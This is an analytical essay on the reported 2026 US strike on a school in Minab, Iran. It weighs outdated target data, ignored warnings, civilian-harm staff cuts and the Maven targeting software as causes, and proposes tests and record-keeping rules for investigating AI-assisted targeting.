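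According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, early investigations indicate that the school was the direct object of a precision strike rather than collateral damage from the attack on the base. The deaths therefore resulted from misidentification based on an outdated record. A casualty limit would probably not have helped, because the forecast would have left out people inside a building thought to be military.

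### Old intelligence and human error

Within two weeks, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry had told journalists that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Nobody could yet explain why the officers had not double-checked the data. Klare quotes officials who attributed the strike to human error in wartime rather than to new technology.

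Albergotti's sources blamed the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists years ahead of a war, and Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That is plausible for a fixed site on a list the US has compiled over decades. But the sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they described was how the military normally handles such a target. They did not know, for example, whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of older and newer images of Minab.

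*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. In the other, in 2021, American forces misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These cases are good evidence that the Pentagon had a problem with targeting long before this war, but they can't show what part the software played in Minab.

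It is also uncertain when the school got onto the list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and it was unclear whether the school was one of them. If it was, someone had considered the site that winter and still taken it for part of the base, whereas an entry inherited from an old list would point to years of neglect.

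### The analyst's note

In June the Los Angeles Times reported that one analyst had noticed the change. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises that report, the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

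The failure was therefore partly technical. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, so an analyst could do the job properly and still have no effect. The outdated embassy address in Belgrade in 1999 was a similar error, although in that case the one person with doubts was able to telephone the task force.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, the military's image probably showed a school too. The image's age may then have mattered less than whether anyone looked at it closely, or whether those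 who looked already believed the file.

It is still unclear whether CENTCOM requested vetting, the optional check of a target's file by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 it was already hard to find people to do the work.

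### Bypassed warnings

In July, Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that important databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders disregarded the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Earlier public accounts had suggested that commanders did not know the data was old. Two sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform for staff to re-verify old intelligence.

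The claim that officers dismissed an alert about old target data is probably the most important detail to emerge since March, but it comes from anonymous sources. No one has published an alert or named the officers who reportedly dismissed it. A warning that a file is old also doesn't show what has changed at the site, so commanders could have known that the Minab file was old without suspecting that the site was a school.

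### Maven and the staff cuts

In September, officials involved in the internal inquiry gave Bloomberg an account in which the software played a larger part. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists the old intelligence, the old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing causes.

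Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, gives the most detailed account. In it, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February. With Maven, staff built and vetted the proposed target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. The officials described several failures that compounded one another, although Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon blames AI. The Pentagon has published nothing.

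The September and March accounts can be reconciled. Maven builds its lists partly from existing records, and heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites reports that Maven adopted the database's incorrect military label without verification. "Maven recommended the site" and "analysts left an old entry on the list" could then describe the same error at two stages. If so, Maven's test accuracy on images has little bearing on the case, because the error came from an existing record rather than a misread image.

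The missing flag is harder to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated alerts. Perhaps the alerts appeared in an older database or platform and did not carry over into Maven because the two systems lacked a connection. Or senior commanders may have dismissed the alerts before the list reached the staff who were relying on Maven to raise them, in which case the software worked but those staff never learned of the alerts. Both explanations are guesses.

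Much early commentary concerned Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, and that Maven is the more important system but has to be judged together with the organisation that uses it. Albergotti describes the language models as scanning and summarising documents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Nothing published so far connects Claude to this target.

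According to the September account, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff of its civilian-harm units by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had been a senior adviser to the civilian-harm programme just over a year earlier. As he followed the news from Minab, he kept thinking about what might have gone differently.

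### The unpublished inquiry

After a major strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. According to Cohen, staff finished both within a week, and the results indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

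A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed and suspected damage control. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the administration later fired the agency's director. The evidence that damage control was the motive is this source's opinion and the sequence of events.

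The missing review would have come after the strike, so its absence did not cause any of the deaths in Minab. A review could have established what the available images showed and when, which would help to show whether the data was at fault or people failed to look at it. It might also have prevented later errors. Sources said that CENTCOM restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, while commanders who could have learned from the interviews were still attacking Iran using target lists that presumably contained other old records.

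The general's report reached CENTCOM in April. On 19 May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing impatience in Congress. The US official who spoke to CNN explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. That may be true, but the delay has left the command whose officers created the coordinates in control of the report on their mistake. On 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

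EconoTimes reported that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A database error alone would not normally be a war crime, so the bypassed warnings could matter a good deal to any legal case because they affect what commanders knew. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Few people dispute this, but it leaves open how much that person knew or could check.

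### What would have prevented the attack

The table below applies the counterfactual test to each failure. "Supported" means the evidence about this strike clearly indicates that avoiding the failure would have prevented it. "Likely" means that prevention also depends on a plausible further step, such as a reviewer recognising the school.

| Change | Would it have prevented the attack on the school? | Reason |
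|---|---|---|
| The target database lists the building as a school | Supported | Experts say the military would have removed a known school from the list |
| Commanders heed the warnings | Likely | A fresh look would probably have found the school, though earlier reviews did not lead to a correction |
| A civilian-harm specialist examines the site | Likely | The school was easy to find in public sources |
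| CENTCOM keeps all ten specialists | Unknown | They might never have reached the Minab file |
| Maven does not recommend the site | Unknown | Planners may have chosen it anyway |
| The campaign moves more slowly | Unknown | Years of peacetime had not corrected the record |

The strongest evidence is for the claim that correcting the record would have prevented the strike. Albergotti's experts said that the military would have taken the site off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Commanders in a hurry might ignore a notice that a file is old, but nothing suggests they would have knowingly attacked a school full of children. The correction would have had to reach the right database, however. The analyst's 2019 note was correct but made no difference.

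Heeding the warnings would have meant looking at the site again. A reviewer with a new image and an internet connection would probably have seen the problem in minutes. The claim that another review would have caught the problem falls short of "supported" because people had already reviewed the building several times. If those reviewers started from the label and looked only for signs of change at a naval base, another review of the same kind could have failed too.

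Restoring the specialists is an uncertain remedy. Suppose ten of them had two twelve-hour days to check 1,000 targets. Each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, enough to search for a school. A single specialist would have less than a minute and a half per target. But specialists might reasonably have concentrated on targets in crowded cities or those with a high casualty forecast, and a supposed naval building on a base would have been a low priority by either measure. They would have protected the school only if someone had asked them to check that the targets had been correctly identified.

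Whether Maven's recommendation caused the harm depends on what planners would have done without it. If CSIS is right that Maven raised the number of first-day strikes tenfold, US forces might have struck around 100 targets that day without it. It is unknown whether the Minab site would have been one of them, but it is quite possible because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a top target. If planners had instead selected the site on the second or third day, the same wrong record could have led to an attack on the building after the children had gone home.

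A slower campaign would not by itself have corrected the record, since the military had already had years to do so. It might have removed the commanders' reason for bypassing the warnings, and any delay of more than a few hours would likely have saved most of the victims. Speed may therefore have contributed more to the number of deaths than to the misidentification, which investigators would miss if they asked only why the missiles hit a school.

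The strike appears to have required both a record that had been wrong for years and a decision to go ahead despite the warnings, so neither makes the other less of a cause.

### Whether waiving a warning is a fault of the rules or of review

A commander who dismisses a warning about old data could be following a bad rule or failing to follow a good one. The 2015 casualty-forecasting method, for example, let commanders accept the risk of using imagery more than 90 days old. Seven-year-old imagery is about 28 times that old, but a commander who was warned and accepted the risk would still have complied with a rule like this. The fault would then be in the rule, which treated imagery from 2019 the same as imagery from the previous autumn.

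If the target-development platform's alerts made re-verification compulsory, the commanders broke the rule and the failure was in review. The public accounts do not establish whether re-verification was compulsory. The New Arab's wording, that the alerts called on staff to re-verify, suggests that it was, but "expediency" is the kind of reason people give for using discretion.

How many targets the commanders' decision covered may matter more than how the alerts were worded. Cohen describes commanders who bypassed warnings about more than one potential target to fill a list. If they decided once that old data was acceptable for the opening strikes, that decision became a rule for everyone below them, even if nobody wrote it down. An analyst who later saw that the Minab file was out of date would have had no grounds for stopping the strike, because commanders had already accepted that risk.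 If they instead considered the Minab warning separately and dismissed it, the failure was a poor review of one target. CNN's account fits the first possibility better, which would put most of the fault in the rules, broadly defined to include verification requirements.

Better training might help if a reviewer misjudged one file. If the cause was a blanket waiver, the military would need to limit what commanders may waive, for instance by blocking any target whose identity nobody has confirmed within a year.

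The commanders would presumably answer that surprise was valuable on the first day of a war, and that ships and crews could leave a base while analysts checked it. This argument is serious for ships and crews but weaker for buildings, which can't move. It also doesn't explain why staff had not checked the site before the order came, when planners had been developing targets in Iran for years.

### Whether software is at fault for passing on an old label

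Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven's specification did not include a check for stale records, the company is right in the sense that the software worked as designed. The software would have processed a corrected label in the same way.

But software that works as designed can still be a cause of harm. Maven apparently took an entry already in a database and presented it as a recommendation. Staff who saw it on the new list may have assumed that it had been checked before it got there. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily have outsized effects because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain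 on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) likewise consider it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target.

The more promising criticism of Maven is that it did not compare the target's label with satellite imagery. The program combines such imagery with other intelligence, so it may have had access to pictures that contradicted the label. It probably did not have the analyst's note, which was in a separate tool. If Maven had the pictures, a comparison could have exposed the error, and Palantir and the Pentagon share responsibility for the choice to design the program without one. If it did not have them, a comparison would have found nothing, and the disconnected databases were the cause.

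After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies "that human review missed". Erfan takes this as a tacit admission. That is a little unfair, since companies often improve products after accidents that were not their fault, and treating every repair as a confession would discourage repairs. But the new functions do indicate that such a check was technically feasible within about seven months of the attack, and they make it harder to argue that detecting bad intelligence is outside the software's job.

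We don't know why CENTCOM's staff believed Maven would flag stale data, and the reason matters a great deal in determining what caused the harm. If Palantir promised this in its training materials, the software didn't work as described. If the staff assumed it because the system seemed capable, they trusted it too much, and their superiors gave them little time to find out whether they were right.

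### Whether more AI would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that AI can take in far more information than the human-led process. This is fairly persuasive given the public evidence that the school had a website, that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and that its play area was visible on Google Earth. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine.

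There is also too much satellite imagery for people to review unaided. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Minab required far less review, because a list of 1,000 targets means 1,000 places to look at. A moderately sized staff could do that in a few days without AI.

False alarms would be the main drawback of an automatic check. In a hypothetical example, ten of 1,000 targets are wrong. A program flags nine of them, along with one in ten of the 990 correct targets. Reviewers have 108 flags to check, of which one in 12 is a real error. At 20 minutes each, this takes 36 hours, or less than four hours for ten people working in parallel. Even in a fast campaign, that would be little time to spend to avoid striking nine buildings full of civilians. The program would still miss the tenth, and reviewers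 might be less likely to catch it because the software had not flagged it.

Public maps are not always reliable. An enemy that knew targets were being checked against them could label a missile depot as a kindergarten, so the program would have to flag the target for human review instead of automatically removing it. The military already has a strong reason to worry about this, since Hegseth alleged after the strike that Iran was using schools to launch attacks.

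The strongest objection is that the military already had automatic warnings about old intelligence before the attack and, by CNN's account, commanders bypassed them. More AI could have produced a better warning, such as "this building has a school's website and a playground". Commanders would have found that much harder to dismiss than a notice that a file was out of date, and it might well have saved the children. But on the eve of a war, they would probably have been just as impatient with a program that produced hundreds of vaguer alerts.

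The military's AI did not catch the error, although it was in use in the same operation and some staff expected it to. Larry Lewis, whose research on civilian harm in Afghanistan found many misidentifications, told O'Connor that the resulting deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis said AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. The system's job in February was to fill the target list. The March claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake therefore holds only for a system designed to check that list.

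## Records and tests that would tell the causes apart

The answers to most of the open questions about Minab, such as which images Maven had and who dismissed the alerts, are in files that the US military holds or should hold. Investigators with access to such files could run seven tests. Rerunning the software, reading the review logs and giving an old case to new reviewers can help explain a single strike. The other four tests measure rates, so they need data on many strikes or nominations.

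| Test | What it needs | Result and likely cause | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the software on original, then corrected data | The version, settings and data used that day | Nomination disappears after correction: data. It stays: software or threshold | The result depends on which data the investigator corrects |
| Compare forecast with actual deaths | A forecast for each strike and an outside count | Forecast 4, toll 4.2 per strike: rules. Forecast 0.5, toll 4: estimation or identification | Averages can hide large errors |
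| Read review logs | Time spent, files opened, refusals, length of queue | Evidence ignored despite spare time: review. Everyone rushed: staffing or orders | An open file doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Seed errors | False nominations and a reliable block on firing | Few caught: weak review | Seeds may be easier to spot than real errors |
| Have fresh reviewers judge old cases | The original file and people who don't know the outcome | Most refuse: original reviewer. Most approve: file, time limit or rules | An exercise lacks the pressure of war |
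| Compare software and human nominations | Two lists made under the same rules | More errors on one list: its source. The same errors on both: shared data | Error rates ignore the length of the list |
| Compare units whose rules changed at different times | Rules, strikes and deaths by unit and date | Deaths fall first where limits tightened first: rules | Targets may move to units with looser limits |

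### Rerunning the software

To repeat a nomination, investigators need the exact version of the program, its settings and every record and image it had that day. The database records are probably the easiest of these to lose. Someone will correct a wrong entry soon after a disaster, and the correction destroys the evidence unless the system keeps the old value and the date of the change.

If rerunning the program on the original data doesn't produce the same nomination, a person may have added the target, or the settings may have been different. Some programs, including most language models, can also give different answers to the same input, so investigators have to run them many times. If a program nominates a clinic in 30 of 100 runs on the original data but in only 2 of 100 on corrected data, the bad data made the nomination much more likely but did not guarantee it.

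When an investigator reruns a targeting program with corrected data, the apparent cause of the error can depend on how the investigator corrects the data. Suppose a database lists a school as a naval building. If the investigator changes the label to "school", any program that relies on the label will drop the target, and the data will seem to be the whole cause. The investigator could instead leave the wrong label in place and add a recent image of the playground. If the program still nominates the building, the software has a weakness because it doesn't effectively check labels against images. Both tests are legitimate, and a report with only one of them will mislead.

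Ranked lists make it even harder to tell the causes apart. If commanders attack the top 1,000 entries, a building ranked 990th may be in that group only because errors in other targets' files put 15 targets below it that should have ranked above it. Correcting the building's own file would not reveal those errors.

### Comparing forecasts with deaths

If an army forecasts an average of 4 civilian deaths per strike and its strikes kill an average of 4.2, commanders knew roughly what they were approving and accepted most of those deaths, which points to the rules of engagement. If the forecast is 0.5 and the strikes kill 4, either the estimate missed people near a real target or the target was wrong.

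Investigators can separate those two explanations by finding out what each strike hit. In a hypothetical set of 200 strikes, the forecasts totaled 100 deaths, but 800 people died. Fifteen strikes hit wrongly identified buildings and killed 600 people. The other 185 hit correctly identified targets and killed 200, against a forecast of about 92. Misidentification explains most of the excess, but the forecasts for correctly identified targets were also less than half the actual number of deaths.

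An average toll close to the forecast can also be misleading. Strikes forecast to kill 4 people each could kill nobody half the time and 8.4 people the other half, for an average of 4.2. If the limit was 5, accurate forecasts would have required commanders to refuse half of these strikes. Investigators therefore need the forecast and toll for each strike.

A casualty limit can also make an unbiased forecasting method look biased. Suppose a strike that would kill 6 people is equally likely to get a forecast of 3 or 9. The forecasts are right on average, but if the limit is 5, commanders approve only the strikes with a forecast of 3. Every approved strike then kills twice as many people as forecast. The limit stops only the overestimates, so the harm comes from the spread of the forecasts and not from a consistent tendency to underestimate.

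These tests depend on an accurate count of the dead. If the army's own count misses most deaths, as the coalition's apparently did in Iraq and Syria, a forecast of 0.5 deaths will look accurate even if it was too low.

### Testing human review

A review log should record how long the reviewer had each nomination open, which images and reports they opened, what warnings appeared, how many other nominations were waiting and whether the reviewer refused it. If a reviewer with no other nominations waiting approved a clinic in 20 seconds without opening the recent image, poor review is the likely cause. If instead the list grew overnight from 50 nominations to 400 and the average check fell from 12 minutes to 90 seconds, the staff spent ten hours checking on both days, so whoever lengthened the list without adding staff caused the short checks.

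Refusals are harder to interpret, because a unit whose reviewers never reject a target may have an excellent target list or careless reviewers. Records of what happened after each objection help, because if commanders overruled most objections, better reviewers would have changed little.

For Minab, a log of dismissed warnings could show whether commanders considered the warning about the school individually. Three hundred dismissals from one account within a minute would mean a blanket waiver. Logs of how long reviewers spend on each file are less reliable once reviewers know they are being timed, since they can leave a file open while doing something else.

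An army could test its reviewers with seeded errors, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose it slips 60 false nominations into the queue and reviewers catch 3, or 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, so even at the top of that range reviewers miss about six errors in seven. With 600 seeds and 30 caught, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 7 percent. Sixty seeds are enough to show that review is very weak, but too few to detect a modest improvement.

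The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors were in the queue. If reviewers caught 2 real errors in the same period and catch 5 percent of all errors, there were about 40, and they missed about 38. Given the confidence interval for the catch rate, the total could be anywhere from 14 to 190. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, which is doubtful because staff can only invent the kinds of mistake they already know about.

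A low catch rate doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. The army could seed another 60 errors and attach a recent image to each. If reviewers caught 30 of those, they were attentive enough and had mainly lacked information.

A seeded false nomination that got past every check could end in a real strike, so the army would need an independent block that stops seeded targets before launch. Placing the seeds in empty desert would be safer still, but reviewers might then recognise them. If the army can manage the risk, seeding could also help train analysts. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, and feedback on the errors they missed is one of the few ways to learn this before a strike goes wrong.

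Once a strike has killed children, almost any earlier approval looks careless. Investigators can reduce this hindsight bias by mixing the strike's file with, say, 40 ordinary ones and giving them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. These reviewers should have the same information and time limit as the original reviewer. If 17 of 20 approve the strike, a different reviewer would probably not have prevented it. If 17 of 20 refuse, the original reviewer's mistake is a likely cause. Investigators can then give other groups either more time or a newer image to see which changes more decisions.

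The fresh reviewers have no commander waiting for an answer, and they may suspect that an exercise contains traps. Both would make them more cautious than reviewers in a war, so the original reviewer would look worse by comparison. The method also would not work on a famous case such as Minab, because nearly all American targeting officers would recognise the file. Investigators would have to substitute a similar site.

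### Comparing lists and units

A fair comparison of software and people would have both prepare target lists for the same area in the same week, under the same rules. Investigators would check both lists against outside evidence. If staff assigned radar stations to the software and hidden commanders to human analysts, the software would look better because its targets were easier.

The comparison also needs a large sample: if people are wrong about 5 percent of targets and software about 3 percent, investigators need roughly 1,500 nominations on each list for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should report the number of errors as well as the rate. A program that is wrong about 3 percent of 5,000 nominations makes 150 errors, while people who are wrong about 5 percent of 500 make 25.

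To measure the effect of a rule, investigators can compare units that adopted it at different times. In an invented example, strikes by a northern brigade kill 6 civilians on average and strikes by a southern brigade kill 5. In March the army lowers the casualty limit in the north only, and the average falls to 3 in the north and 4 in the south. The drop of 1 in the south must have another cause, such as civilians leaving the area. If that cause had the same effect in the north, the new limit accounts for about 2 of the drop of 3 there. When the south gets the new limit in June, its average should also fall by about 2.

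But the two fronts may not have much in common, especially if the army tightened the rules in the north after a disaster there, as in Afghanistan in 2009. Commanders might also pass risky targets from the northern brigade to the southern one, where the limit is still loose. Deaths would then fall in the north and rise in the south, and the comparison would overstate the number of lives saved by the tighter rules.

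### Who holds the records

No single organisation holds everything these tests need. For an American strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the history of the target record, and the regional command has the approvals, the casualty forecast and the damage assessments. The Pentagon and Palantir presumably hold Maven's old versions and settings between them. The best counts of the dead often come from reporters and outside groups such as Airwars. Even the simplest test, comparing forecast casualties with actual deaths, is therefore difficult because it requires both military records and outside counts.

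Some of the records may not exist. The military could not tell Airwars whether AI had supported a 2024 strike in Iraq, so either it had kept no record of this or the record was hard to find. In Gaza, officers forecast civilian deaths before strikes but rarely counted the dead afterwards. At Minab, the standard post-strike intelligence review was still missing in July.

### American duties to keep and disclose records

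American policy contains a fairly clear duty to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war. Just Security cites Instruction 5810.01E from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which makes both mandatory. Under international law, a credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate.

But this kind of duty to investigate applies only when someone suspects a violation. If a strike hits a real depot and kills four people, as forecast and within a lawful limit, nobody suspects a violation, so nobody has to investigate. Comparing forecast deaths with actual deaths requires records of these ordinary strikes. An investigation also comes too late if a contractor has already replaced the software version used in the strike, unless another rule requires the contractor to keep the old one. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff could collect such records, but few of those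 staff reportedly remain after the cuts.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is even less helpful. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the original definition, under which an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Software that recommends a target to an officer who approves the attack does not fit that definition.

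The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government paper for UN talks, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. That flexibility makes sense for a missile defence system that has seconds to react, but because of it, an investigator can't tell from the phrase alone whether a 20-second check was too short.

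As late as July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. A new definition could bring Maven under the directive, but a separate record-keeping rule for targeting software would be simpler. It could require the military to keep the software version, settings, database state, forecast and review log for every strike, whether or not anyone calls the software a weapon.

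### International rules and advisory software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires governments to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. These reviews examine a weapon in general, so they can't show what went wrong in a particular strike. But if a review's file contains test results, investigators could compare the error rate in testing with performance in the field.

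It is disputed whether software that only advises people needs such a review, and a new UN definition has complicated the question. On 4 September 2026, government experts agreed on a set of elements for possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target and kill "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

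On a plain reading, the definition excludes Maven and Lavender because a person approves each attack. It sets no minimum for what that person must do, so a hurried approval might be enough to exclude a system.

EJIL: Talk! points out a possible exception. The definition only requires the components to operate "together", and it depends on what the system can do. In a network of sensors, analytical programs and weapons, a program that isn't a weapon could count as part of one because it may supply targets to an autonomous weapon, and it might then need an Article 36 review. For example, a program that ranks targets for officers could come under the definition if the army also connected it to an autonomous drone. It is unclear whether governments intended this.

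An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), indicates what such rules might require. It called for legal reviews of new systems and of major changes to how existing ones choose targets, for realistic testing, and for measures against automation bias. It would have required states to have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations of the law of war. It didn't require them to log what a system did or to keep the software version, which an investigator would need to rerun anything.

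Governments changed the draft before they adopted it. According to an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. At the same meeting, Russia opposed any additional restrictions and said each state should choose its own methods of human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

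At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, governments gave the experts two years to draw up rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

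The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting all others. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding agreement should include. But rules for weapons that choose their own targets would probably not have applied to the strike on Minab because, as far as anyone has reported, people approved the attack. If the experts keep the September definition, their rules will affect most advisory software only where it is connected to an autonomous weapon.

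### Proposals for independent investigation

Just Security reports that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN special rapporteurs have called for an independent investigation of Minab. The article argues that the law requires the inquiry to be thorough, independent and public. It also raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the site after the first explosion and before the later missiles, or whether the military had programmed them all in advance. Launch records should answer that question.

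Investigations of these cases could follow the model of civil aviation, where accident investigators work separately from prosecutors and try to prevent the next crash instead of assigning guilt. The US Air Force similarly has a safety board that takes testimony about its own crashes in confidence, and a separate board that gathers evidence for legal use. An analyst who had skipped a check would have less reason to hide it from such a safety board.

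Confidentiality does more harm after a strike on civilians than after an air crash. Bereaved families may learn less about who made which decision, and the strike may have been a crime, so the safety investigation could not replace a legal one. Airlines also have a strong commercial reason to find out why their aircraft crash, whereas an army that has killed foreign civilians has less to gain from a full explanation.

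Investigators would at least need authority from outside the command that carried out the strike. At Minab, even the outside general's report went to CENTCOM. Investigators with security clearance could report to an inspector general or to Congress instead. They would also need the power to freeze records within hours, before anyone corrected the database or updated the model.

### Secrecy and speed

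Armies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. An enemy that knew the score threshold could try to keep its fighters' scores below it. If it learned that reviewers caught only 5 percent of errors, it could plant false signals to provoke a strike on civilians and then publicise the deaths.

Investigators with clearance can run all seven tests without publishing thresholds, images or catch rates. Disclosing the time and place of each strike would improve the tests, though, because outside groups need both to match their counts to particular strikes. An army could usually release that information afterwards with little risk, because the enemy already knows where the bombs fell.

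Speed is a weaker objection, since software can keep most of the records automatically. If each target's file took up 5 gigabytes, the files for the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would total 65 terabytes, a small amount for a military data centre. One seeded error for every 100 real nominations would add about 1 percent to reviewers' work.

Counting the dead takes a long time, especially where investigators can't visit, but they don't have to examine every strike. If they chose 200 at random and found that 10 hit the wrong target, the estimated misidentification rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 9 percent. A random sample would also include strikes on ordinary buildings whose owners have no government to complain for them. In Iran, investigators might have to rely on satellite images, local reports and telephone interviews, so some of the 200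 cases would remain unresolved.

Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without that check, Lewis said, an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Most of the seven tests support this view, because investigators can't explain errors or compare error rates until they know which strikes went wrong. Seeded errors are the main exception, since the army knows in advance that each seed is false.

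If a strike kills four people, commanders may have accepted four deaths or expected none, and investigators can't tell which from the death count alone. They also need the original forecast, so the army has to save the forecast, the data and the software version before it knows whether it will need them.

Military leaders may also pay more attention to the number of strikes than to civilian deaths. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, criticised an excessive focus on how many targets American forces struck. Software counts strikes almost instantly, while a reliable count of civilian deaths can take months. Commanders who judge a targeting program by its strike count will probably think it is working well even if civilian deaths are rising.

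### Reasons to blame another part of the chain

Each party can choose a test that favours it. A software company can rerun its program with the label corrected and report that the error disappears. The agency that kept the wrong label can show the latest image to new reviewers, who will probably refuse the strike. Commanders can stress that the software never flagged the old data. All three claims could be accurate, because the strike may have required all of these failures together.

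Political leaders also have preferences about which cause is blamed. In January 2026, the month before the attack on Minab, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, according to O'Connor. For a leader who has made that promise, human error is a more convenient explanation than a software flaw. Opponents of military AI have an incentive to blame the software.

Investigators usually give more weight to an admission that harms the speaker's own side. By that standard, reports that American commanders bypassed warnings seem more credible than a Pentagon denial would. But outsiders don't know whether CNN's anonymous sources worked for those commanders or for an office that wanted to blame them.

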